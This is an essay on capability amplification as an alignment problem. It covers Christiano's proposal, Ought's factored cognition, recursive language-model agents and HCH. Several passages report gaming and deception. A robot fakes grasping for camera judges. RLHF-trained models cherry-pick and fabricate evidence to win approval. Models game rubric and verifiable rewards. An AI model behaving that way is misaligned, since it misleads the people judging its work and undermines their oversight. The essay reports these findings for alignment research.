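# Capability amplification as an alignment research problem

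## The problem: directing AI on work that people cannot check

Capability amplification is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what the people they work for want. The problem is how to make a trusted decision-maker more capable, by giving it more time, helpers and tools, without losing whatever made it trustworthy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, posed the problem in an October 2016 essay, *Capability amplification*. He wanted a way to specify what a powerful AI system should do on work that no person can demonstrate or check.

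"Alignment" has a narrow meaning here. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views that he endorsed as reasonable, describes an aligned assistant as one that is actually trying to help its operator. Such an assistant can still make mistakes, and its operator can still want bad things. The agenda does not aim to prevent wars or dictatorships, except by giving better help to people who want to prevent them.

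### Where training signals come from

A learning system starts out behaving more or less at random and improves through many small adjustments. The direction of each adjustment comes from a training signal, which can be any measure of how good the system's output was or example of what it should have been, such as a correct label, a demonstration to copy or a numerical reward. In practice somebody has to produce this signal, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out, though textbooks usually take it as given. A system that learns from the wrong signal learns the wrong behaviour.

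*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts training signals by source. Some are algorithmic. In the board game Go, a short program can work out who won, as many millions of times as training requires. Other signals come from people. No hand-coded program can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a cat, but a person can, so people label photographs and the system adjusts until its answers match theirs.

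Other work is "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can supply the ideal design for a learner to copy. A person can compare two proposals, but their opinion may be far from the best available. The real evidence is how well the system serves the city, which takes about ten years to find out. Even the toy problems in the same paper took tens of millions of examples to learn from correct answers, so a signal with a ten-year delay is of no practical use.

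Algorithmic signals have since greatly improved AI in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, but have improved it less elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with different signals on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies. A model rewarded only for correct answers to mathematics problems scored 29.9, while one trained on ordinary chat requests and rewarded by a learned model of people's preferences scored 61.2. More checkable material did not close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from the web scored 30.3. AlpacaEval 2 relies on an AI judge, so these scores measure that judge's preferences, but they suggest that skill at checkable work does not automatically transfer to other work.

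### Copying people, pleasing them, and simple goals

One response is to have the system imitate people. This is fairly safe, since a good copy of a careful engineer behaves like a careful engineer, but it caps the system at roughly the engineer's level, and Christiano wanted systems that improve on human abilities. Training penalizes any difference from what the engineer would do, even when the system's idea is better. A model that imitates thousands of people may know more than any one of them, but this training doesn't push it to judge a transit plan better than they do.

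Another response is to let the system try things and reward whatever people approve of. People can often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves, so approval reaches further than imitation. The trouble is that approval depends on how the work looks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot whose task was to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. (They improved the judge's view and left the robot alone, an approach that will return.)

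*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect in text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and a second model learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. The researchers had a model argue for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and gave readers three minutes to decide which answer was right. RLHF with a reward model built for this task raised readers' approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence and sometimes to fabricate it.

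Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Training favours whatever wins approval, including false arguments when they persuade. The models were small and three minutes is a short time, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to how well a patient expert would judge a current system's work. But the pattern has persisted. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an account of daily work mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that the models were improving faster at making output seem good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. The author gave about a 70% chance that the particular behaviour he saw would shrink greatly within a year, but thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts disagree.

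A plain goal can replace human judgement when it covers everything we want. Christiano's examples of plain goals are picking the winning move in a game and minimising the probability that a bridge falls down. The game goal is fine because winning is all that anyone wants from a move. The bridge goal leaves out cost, traffic, looks and the people living underneath, so a very heavy bridge closed to all vehicles would satisfy it. Writing down everything we want would be an enormous project, and much of what we want concerns effects over decades, which brings back the ten-year delay.

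In practice, people pick a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of user satisfaction, which is decent evidence that a service benefits society until a system starts maximising the ratings and can do so by manipulating users or keeping up fraudulent appearances.

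Better measurement helps only partly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that models can game even rewards that a program can verify. The guide rates the gap between proxy and goal as low for mathematics with exact answers and high for filling in web forms, where a model can game the reward by collecting partial credit for individual fields. For open-ended work, developers often grade against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger graders reduced the gaming but did not end it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges working without a rubric preferred the model from before training.

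### Christiano's proposal

Christiano proposed defining a step that turns a given policy into a better one, rather than defining good behaviour directly. He uses "policy" to mean any rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A chess program is a policy, and so is a person thinking for an hour. The capability amplification problem is to use a starting policy, A, usually many times and along with any other available tools, to implement a better policy, A⁺.

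His worked example is deliberately humble. Someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A is a question-answering system, and when asked this directly it replies that it doesn't know. So the person asks it three easier questions:

1. How do you quantify solubility in water? A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
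2. How much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water? A answers 360 grams.
3. How much sugar will dissolve in a litre? A answers 2 kilograms.

The person divides 2,000 by 360, gets a little over 5.5, and replies that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. That reply is the output of A⁺, the better policy, which is the whole arrangement, including the person. The system A has not changed and still can't answer the original question.

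The standard for a good answer in this example came from the person's choices, and nobody wrote it down. The person asked for a measure first, used the same amount of water for both substances, and compared the two numbers. These choices are trivial in the solubility case, but in the transit case they would include how to weigh a shorter commute against a demolished street. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model learning from the combined system would pick up such value judgements along with the skill. The example shows how the step works but not how far it reaches, since anyone with a kitchen scale could have answered the question. Christiano introduced the terms reachability and obstruction for the separate questions of how far repeated steps can go and what blocks them.

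He gave two reasons for thinking this problem is easier than alignment as a whole. First, people start with a policy only slightly weaker than the one they want, instead of having to find a good policy from scratch. Second, A⁺ can be very slow, while a solution to the general problem must be efficient. In his set-up, A takes one second to run and the people implementing A⁺ have a day, so they could consult A tens of thousands of times even if they asked one question at a time.

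Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the first reason in a comment on the essay. He argued that if an efficient method could improve any weak policy, you could apply it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights and solve everything. So having a weaker policy can't be much of an advantage by itself. It helps if that policy is already aligned and fairly strong, as a person's is, and Shah thought the allowance of time and computing power was even more promising. This seems right, and it fits Christiano's construction. He starts from an empty policy that does nothing, and its first amplification is whatever people can work out for themselves, so the trust comes from the people.

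Christiano was not sure that the advantages were significant, and wrote that the problem might just be a restatement of the original one. He judged it less tractable than the other problems he had outlined, unlikely to suit machine-learning researchers interested in alignment, and perhaps better for people with a philosophical bent. One reader, Liam Donovan, was very surprised by this assessment because he thought the rest of Christiano's series implied the opposite. Two years later, Christiano co-authored a machine-learning paper on the subject. It described training models by iterated amplification, a method that alternates between amplifying a model and training a new one on the result.

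Capability amplification, in Christiano's sense, means combining many uses of a policy that people already trust into a better one. "Better" means that they would be at least as happy with the amplified policy in any situation likely to arise, so a higher test score would not be enough. The term does not cover the usual ways of making AI more capable, such as larger models, more data and more practice on checkable tasks. A larger model is a new policy, and people have to find out again whether they can trust it. Whether trust carries over from the original policy to the amplified one is also an open question, as *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* acknowledges.

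### Producing an answer and evaluating one

The solubility example is about producing an answer, but training mostly requires evaluating answers that the learner has already produced. The two can differ greatly in difficulty. A Sudoku, for example, can take hours to solve and a minute to check. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

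Checking work is not always easier than doing it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a counterexample, also from Sudoku. Suppose the task is to hand in a partly filled grid that can be extended to a full solution. A system that has privately solved the puzzle can do this at once, but a checker who sees only the partial grid may have to solve the puzzle to know whether it can be extended. If the system also hands over its full solution, checking is easy again. Christiano suspected that the gap between creating and evaluating was superficial anyway. He thought that once a group can evaluate arguments, creating them together becomes much easier.

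On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise* that output on this scale will exhaust the limited human attention that mathematics depends on. Their objection gives little reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked. It matters more for questions that proof checking does not resolve, such as whether the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant and whether the result is worth building on.

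Outside mathematics, there is often no checker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper's main example is deciding whether a body of experiments shows that the next AI model is safe. Most sciences correct such errors by trying again, but here people might discover the error only after the model is in use, when it could be too late to correct it.

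### Dividing tasks and assisting judges

Researchers have mostly taken two routes to a better training signal. One is to divide the task until each piece is small enough for a person to do or to judge. In OpenAI's example, a person who can't defend a whole computer network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting eventually produces questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The pieces need not all be easy because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, division is useful as long as people judge each piece more reliably than they would judge the whole. Nobody yet knows whether that holds for alignment research.

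The other route keeps the task whole and gives the judge an AI assistant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that people evaluate each new AI system with help from systems they have already trained. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) applies both routes to an existing case, an AI-written statement meant to represent the opinions of 1,000 people. No supervisor can keep 1,000 opinions in mind and notice that the statement includes one nobody expressed. The supervisor could check the statement against small batches of opinions, have a second AI point out passages that look invented, or do both.

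Either approach can lose what it was meant to protect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but splitting the task had left out the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

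## How many weak thinkers are combined into a stronger one

Dividing a task among workers requires deciding what each worker sees, how answers are returned, and when to stop dividing. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research non-profit Ought, draws mostly on Christiano's work. It starts with a very simple arrangement and adds features one at a time. The basic unit is a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for one short task, however large the group becomes.

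Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes, a computer, and the ability to hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Every copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on. You probably couldn't answer a question about a field of physics you had never heard of on your own. Factored cognition tries to solve such problems by combining many small contributions from workers who each see only a fragment of the problem.

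### A single question, then a relay

The simplest procedure gives the question to one worker and returns the reply. Ought writes this as f(x, n) = H(x), where x is the task and n is the maximum number of times the procedure may call a worker. This procedure can solve only what a person can solve in 15 minutes.

A relay does better. One worker starts on the problem and leaves notes, and the next worker reads the notes and carries on. With three workers, this is

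f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first. Each worker can see from the number how many calls remain, so whoever gets a 0 knows to finish. The group can now think, sketch and revise for as long as there are workers. But each worker has to read the old notes and write new ones within the 15 minutes, so notes that take ten minutes to read leave only five for the problem. A relay is also slow, since a thousand workers in a row take 250 hours.

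### Recursion and its cost

Recursion lets a worker put questions to other workers, who can ask questions in turn. Ought's example is 351 × 5019. The top worker sees the question, an empty space to work in and a place for the reply. She asks three sub-questions:

| Sub-question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

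She then replies 1,761,669. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who sees only that question. The worker given 300 × 5019 could ask someone for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros to the answer, without learning that anybody wanted 351 × 5019. Most people could do this multiplication alone in a few minutes, but the same steps work for multiplications that would take one person all day.

The 15-minute limit is hard to apply in practice. If the top worker's clock runs while she waits, the entire tree of workers has to finish within her 15 minutes. If her clock stops, she can keep thinking while she waits, which breaks the rule. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new person each time an answer arrives, though anything the previous person didn't write down is lost. Each worker could instead write a simple program that combines the answers, but then she can't change her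 plan when an answer surprises her.

Workers also need a reason to stop delegating, so Ought gives every workspace a budget. When a worker asks a sub-question, she sets the most that answering it may use. The answer comes back with a report of how much was used, and the system deducts that amount from her budget. She can use the remainder for something else. With no limit at all, the procedure becomes HCH, Christiano's idealised human who can consult endless copies of themselves.

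Budgets matter because trees grow quickly. If every worker asks b sub-questions and the delegation goes d levels down, the number of workspaces is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

With b = 3 and d = 5, that is (729 − 1)/2 = 364 workspaces, or 91 hours of work. Ten levels would take 88,573 workspaces and about 22,000 hours. If a new person takes over after every answer, the 364 workspaces need 727 people, one to start each workspace and one more for each of the 363 sub-questions. In the thought experiment with 100 copies each, two levels take 10,101 workspaces.

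### Pointers to data too large to read

Recursion alone can't sort a list of a million numbers, which any laptop can do in a second. The top worker can't read the list in 15 minutes, and she can't give half of it to someone else because she would have to write that half into the question.

Pointers are labels that stand for pieces of data, and they solve this because a worker can pass one on without opening it. In Ought's notation, square brackets hide part of a question, so "What is [300] × [5019]?" reaches the next worker as "What is #1 × #2?" She can open #2 and see 5019, or leave both closed and ask someone else whether #1 equals 1.

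The top worker can now receive the request "Sort list #1". Using a standard sorting method, she asks for the list in two halves, asks a separate worker to sort each half, and asks another to merge the results. The merging worker only has to find out which half has the smaller first number, put that number at the front, and ask for a merge of what remains. Pointers therefore make the task possible without anybody having to read the whole list, but it takes close to 20 million comparisons, which would take 5 million hours at 15 minutes each.

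Ought stores a book in the same way, as a chain of pointers that each open to a sentence or two and a pointer to the rest. A worker asked for a summary can open the first few links and delegate the remainder. No worker has to read the whole book, but somebody still has to judge what matters. The worker who summarises chapter 3 may leave out a minor character who is revealed as the murderer in chapter 30.

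### Reusing answers

Caching reduces the number of calls to workers. Before calling a worker, the system checks whether anyone has already faced an identical workspace, and if so it repeats what that person did. This avoids few calls when every workspace shows different numbers, but many when the numbers are hidden, because a workspace containing #1 looks the same whatever #1 stands for.

Ought's example is finding the length of a list. The worker asks whether list #1 is empty. If the answer is yes, she replies 0. If it is no, she asks for the rest of the list, asks how long that is, asks for one more than that number, and replies with the result. These six recorded actions cover lists of any length, though sub-questions such as adding one to a number need recorded actions of their own. Similarly, if the sorting workers compare numbers one digit at a time, there are only 100 possible pairs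 of digits, so almost none of the 20 million comparisons has to go to a person, though a computer still has to carry out all the steps.

In the best case, all the workspaces on each level of the 364-workspace tree look identical and nobody needs to open a pointer, so six workspaces, one per level, are enough. Arithmetic and sorting come close to this case, but judging whether a street is worth demolishing for a faster bus route doesn't, because the worker has to look at the particular street.

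### Follow-up questions and open workspaces

In plain recursion, a helper disappears after one answer. Ought's next addition lets workers point to helpers as well as to data. For example, if @1 is a helper who hasn't heard anything yet, a worker can ask @1 for the size of a football field and get back an answer and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same helper after that exchange. She can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would make no sense to @1. She can return to @2 repeatedly, starting from the same point each time, or have two helpers debate a question and report their arguments.

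People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so in practice a different person handles each message and relies on the written record. The first person's notes therefore limit how well the next person can handle a follow-up.

Answers so far have been final, so if the top worker splits the question badly, the result is wrong however well everybody else does. Ought addresses this by keeping every workspace open to revision. For example, the answer to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts as "I don't know". Workers then take turns making one small improvement to whichever workspace they see, or pass if they have nothing to add. When an answer changes, the system updates the workspace where the question was asked and marks that workspace as stale, meaning somebody should look at it again.

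Each worker now has to get only one small change right. But something has to choose which workspace comes next, and no worker sees enough of the tree to do it. An algorithm could cycle through them all, which might eventually work but would waste a lot of effort. Budgets also become harder to define when no workspace is ever finished. And when workers overwrite old material, later ones can't see why an earlier worker abandoned an approach, so they may try it again.

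Open workspaces also help with conversations. Ought suggests keeping the transcript behind a pointer, treating each new user message as a change to it, and working out the next reply from the updated version. The group then redoes only the work that depended on what changed.

### Reflection and meta-execution

A tree can fail even when every step looks sensible to the worker who took it, because no worker sees the whole tree. Reflection gives workers a command that turns the entire tree into data and returns a pointer to it. They can ask which parts of the tree used the budget, or whether any part searched through more than a million possibilities. A worker who doesn't know which unit to use can find out what her answer is for if the data includes the workspaces above her own.

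The weakness is that the tree is far too large for anyone to read in 15 minutes, so the group has to study it in pieces, using the same methods whose failures it hopes to find. Ought says there may be a bootstrapping problem, in which the group could fix its reasoning if it understood large computations, but can't understand them until its reasoning works.

In all the procedures above, each worker still decides on her own what to do next. Meta-execution divides that decision among a group too. The system asks the group "What action should we take in context #1?" and hides the original question behind layers of pointers. For example, #1 might open to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and #2 might open to a word that starts with letter #4.

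This makes caching work better, because a decision made without the details applies in many contexts. It may also let the group handle material that would mislead or disturb a person who read it whole. But it takes far more workspaces. If a tree of 364 workspaces replaces each of 364 single decisions, the total is 132,496. The workers also lose much of what they are good at, since a person who sees one letter at a time can't simply read a sentence and understand it.

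### Any computation, but whose judgement?

Recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that with enough workers it can carry out any computation that a computer can. One way to show this is to have the workers simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a tape of symbols and a table of rules. Pointers can represent the tape by linking each square to its neighbours. A worker opens one square, looks up the rule for the symbol there, and passes the updated tape to the next worker.

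This is weak evidence for amplification. A crowd could run a chess program this way and beat a grandmaster, even if none of its members knew how to play. It could just as easily run a program designed to deceive whoever reads the output. The workers would be following rules they didn't understand, so their good sense and good intentions would have no effect on the result. People would have to trust whoever wrote the program, whereas Christiano wanted them to be able to trust the result because of the workers. The hard part is getting workers with 15 minutes each to find a good method for the problem through steps they understand.

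Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved a similar result for language models, which can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window. A model that calls itself on subtasks, each in a fresh context, can solve some problems with an exponentially shorter window than a model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence would need. This advantage depends on deep recursion, because a model limited to a fixed number of levels can do no more than one that periodically summarises its own notes.

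The construction also simulates a computer step by step, with each call tracking a time step and a tape position. The simulation may need exponentially many levels, and repeated calls can greatly increase the total work unless their results are cached. So the theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists for every computable problem, but not that a model would find it or that the pieces would make sense to a person checking them.

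### Language models that delegate

Current AI systems use several of these constructions. *Spine* (2026) notes in its survey of such systems that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code can both hand subtasks to other agents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and can start sub-agents of its own, down to three levels by default. This limit serves the same purpose as Ought's budget, but is cruder.

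*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the closest match to Ought's pointers. The system stores a long document outside the model's context. The model first receives little more than the document's length and first few words, then writes code that opens parts of the document and calls a model on them. Because the calls come from code, a short loop can make thousands of them, while a model that had to write out each request would soon run out of space to write them.

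One of their tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a document. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, although the document fitted easily into its context window. It scored 43.9 when it could access the document through code but couldn't delegate. Sub-calls to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, raised the score to 58.0, and three levels of recursion raised it to 76.0. Weaker helpers therefore improved a stronger model's result, but more than half of the gain came from accessing the document through code.

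Extra levels of recursion didn't help every model. On a simpler test, Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 with one level and 32.0 with three. It often made syntax errors in its code, and sub-calls that also wrote code added more. Splitting a task can also hurt a model that doesn't need it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports a small replication, with 20 questions per condition, in which Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on the same kind of test without recursion, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two.

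The most informative result concerns who chooses the split. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They compared the model alone, the model with code and sub-calls, and the same system with hints on how to decompose the problems. The figures are percentages solved:

| Subject | Model alone | With sub-calls | With sub-calls and hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
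| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse when it could delegate, until people told it how to split the work. They gave it only text hints, without new tools or changes to the model. GPT-5.2 could evidently carry out a good decomposition more reliably than it could find one. This gives some support to the general approach, but people supplied the decomposition, which is the hardest part to supply for an open-ended problem. A transit plan, for example, may lack the clear structure that hints could describe in the test problems.

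Newer models still have trouble with this choice. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, compared a single agent with three general methods for dividing work, using GPT-5.6 Luna. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored 77.1 and the delegating methods scored between 69.1 and 73.1. On everyday tasks, the single agent scored lowest, at 62.3, and the others scored between 62.8 and 67.2.

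They attribute this to differences in how the steps of a task depend on each other. They drew each task as a network of steps and looked for links whose removal would cut the network into separate parts. Such links are good places to delegate because only one result has to cross them. The everyday tasks had almost three on average, while the coding tasks had fewer. An agent that delegated only where it predicted such a link scored 74.4 on everyday tasks but did slightly worse than the single agent on coding, where the best policy was mostly not to delegate. Deeper delegation didn't help either. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 63.2 as the limit on delegation depth rose from one level to three.

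In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread across 260 configurations with older models. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning in which each step depended on the last.

Giving workers only their own subproblems does have one benefit, which is better accuracy on problems longer than those in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested expressions, giving some models all the working so far and others only the current subproblem. Both kinds were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the models given all the working did much worse, while the others stayed accurate on all but the longest. A model given only the subproblem has to solve it, but one given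 all the working can instead learn to copy a number that happens to match the answer, which fails when the surrounding context changes.

Models often split tasks badly, so some researchers now train them to do it better. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on crafting puzzles of medium difficulty, in which making one item first requires making others. The model could then solve much harder puzzles than those in training by delegating to copies of itself, up to ten levels deep. In some other experiments, an agent also earned a bonus for the share of its subtasks that succeeded. They used the share rather than the number so that an agent couldn't earn more just by creating more subtasks.

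A high success rate doesn't show that the subtasks were worth doing, and a subtask that a model has just invented has no answer key. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the parent agent write down the success criteria before its helper started, so that the parent couldn't fit them to the result. They also rewarded each delegation according to how much of the finished work it covered, but only if the whole task succeeded. The complete method beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another. It relies on checking whether the whole task succeeded, which people can't do for a transit plan.

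## What combining cannot reach

When a recursive agent fails because it split a task badly, better training might fix the problem. Christiano also wanted to know which limits would remain even with the best possible way of combining workers. He meant amplification to define good behaviour for powerful systems, so his proposal would set no standard for work beyond those limits.

### Reachability and obstructions

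Christiano starts with a class of policies, 𝒜, that we can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. He writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is then reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, meaning that one amplification of A is already at least as good as C.
- Some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

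Reaching C can therefore take a chain of policies, each of which, when amplified, is at least as good as the next. A⁺ may take a day to run, which is far too slow for 𝒜, so getting further requires finding a fast policy B that A⁺ at least matches, and then amplifying B.

Under a simpler definition, A would reach C if amplifying A repeatedly ever produced a policy that matches C. Rohin Shah worked out in a comment why Christiano had avoided this definition. With it, A might reach B and B might reach C even though A never reaches C. This can happen if a worse policy is a better building block. For example, a policy that gives slightly worse answers but shows all its working might please users less and still be more useful to someone combining many answers.

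Chris Leong, another commenter, thought that this made Christiano's definition less useful. To use a detour through a worse policy, you need a way to pick the policy that amplifies best, and he doubted that anyone could find a tractable method. A third commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that the number of candidates is exponential. So a policy counts as "reachable" if a path to it exists, even though people may have no practical way to find that path.

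The definition works better for stating limits. An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a weaker part, 𝓛, and a stronger part, 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 has an amplification at least as good as even one policy in 𝓗. If C is not reachable from A, an obstruction separates them. To construct it, let 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain the rest, including C. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave a result at least as good as some policy in 𝓗, that second policy would also be reachable from A, so it would already be in 𝓛. Conversely, if an obstruction has A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗, then C is not reachable from A, because any chain between them would need a link from 𝓛 to 𝓗, which the obstruction rules out.

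Christiano wanted research to produce both a procedure that reaches many policies from the empty policy and an obstruction showing that the procedure can't reach any more. A reader called rmoehn objected that this looks circular, since people can't sort policies into weaker and stronger without knowing what good behaviour is, which amplification was supposed to define. The objection has some force, and Christiano raised a related question himself when he wrote that people who find an obstruction should ask whether they can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in 𝓗 at all.

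### Repeated amplification and HCH

Suppose people start from the empty policy, ∅, which does nothing. Let H stand for what a person can do in a day with any tools other than the policy they are amplifying. The first amplification, ∅⁺, uses only H. The second, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, so we can rewrite it in terms of H alone. The same is true of every later step.

These policies are easy to describe but take an enormous amount of human work to run. Suppose each person asks one question per second for a day, and each answer takes somebody else a day. Then ∅⁺ takes one day of human work, ∅⁺⁺ takes about 237 years, and ∅⁺⁺⁺ takes about 20 million years.

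Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged. No computer could run Ω, but Christiano argued that anything Ω can't do is unreachable. To see why, assume that a better policy never has a worse amplification. If ∅⁺ ⪰ B, then ∅⁺⁺ ⪰ B⁺, and if B⁺ ⪰ C, then ∅⁺⁺ ⪰ C. Repeating this along any chain shows that amplifying ∅ enough times gives a policy at least as good as any the chain reaches, and Ω is the limit of those amplifications. If worse policies sometimes amplify better, as Leong suggested, the argument fails and a chain could reach something Ω can't do.

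This turns a question about AI into one about organising people. If nobody can design a way for copies of a person, with one day each, to do a task together, nobody can design an amplification procedure that reaches it either. It also supports Shah's doubt about how much a weaker policy helps, because rewriting everything in terms of H removes the weaker policy and leaves only people and an enormous amount of time. Shah was fairly optimistic that a person thinking for long enough could reach what we now call superhuman performance, but he noted that amplification also requires the thinking to be structured in a particular way.

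Ω is very similar to HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which Christiano defined in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

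The recursion never ends if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, and the copies form an infinite tower that does no work. It ends if he answers the questions he can and breaks the others into smaller ones. More than one machine may also fit the definition. A commenter called cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever hears it into repeating it. A machine that always gives this answer imitates Hugh perfectly, because Hugh would give the same answer after hearing it. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions need not end, and that ruling out the bad ones would take some work. Ought's budgets and building up from the empty policy both avoid endless chains, but neither stops a persuasive bad answer from spreading through a finite tree.

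In the original version, now called weak HCH, the copies only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk directly to one another and share an external memory. Most people mean the weak version when they say HCH, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, while Christiano came to mean the strong one. Even weak HCH could in principle do all the mental work of an economy the size of America's, since it can imitate one person thinking for a long time, then a team of such people, then a team of teams.

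### A function stored in one person's head

Christiano gives an example of something that no amount of combining can reach. Suppose your brain contains a random function, f. Someone reads you a string of 0s and 1s at one digit per second, and you reply with a 0 or a 1. Your replies to other strings give no clue to your reply to this one, so the only way to learn it is to ask you.

If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can read you more than N digits. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that people could build if they knew f, your reply to each string of digits, only for strings of up to N digits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 uses only that policy and at most N seconds of your time. Neither provides any information about f on longer strings, so the amplified policy is also in 𝓛. Amplification that starts from a policy in 𝓛 therefore can't produce one that depends on your reply to even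 one string of N + 1 digits.

With a one-day procedure, the limit is 86,400 digits. More copies of you don't help, because each copy also has only one day. Splitting the string doesn't help either, because your replies to the two halves provide no information about your reply to the whole.

How much this matters depends on what f represents. If f is only noise, other noise would work just as well. If f encodes a person's values, an amplified system might never learn them fully, since working them out could take long reflection or even neuroscience. Christiano thought this was tolerable because the system could still know that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want the system to fall behind its competitors. It could learn the rest later.

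A commenter objected that a poor understanding of "terrible" is what goes wrong in stories about genies, and that a fast computer could do the damage before human control made any difference. Christiano had conceded part of this in the essay, writing that such a system would have to be especially conservative or risk doing terrible things in the short term. He worried more about the case where f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. Systems without that information might lose out to systems that have it.

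Some human skills are a little like f. The *FAQ* mentions translation, which people can do without being able to explain much of how they do it. A group translating in small pieces might have to rely on the fact that one phrase usually goes with another, and be unable to break that down further. By contrast, HCH could play Go very well by searching through exponentially many moves and replies. That would take an impossible number of workers, but none of them would need to know more than the rules. HCH has no size limit, so it never runs short of computation.

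### A textbook that none of its authors understands

Christiano's other example, which involves no secret information, is writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, using people who have one day each and have never encountered calculus. The natural approach needs at least one person who understands the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to any of them in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people who each lack it, and they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

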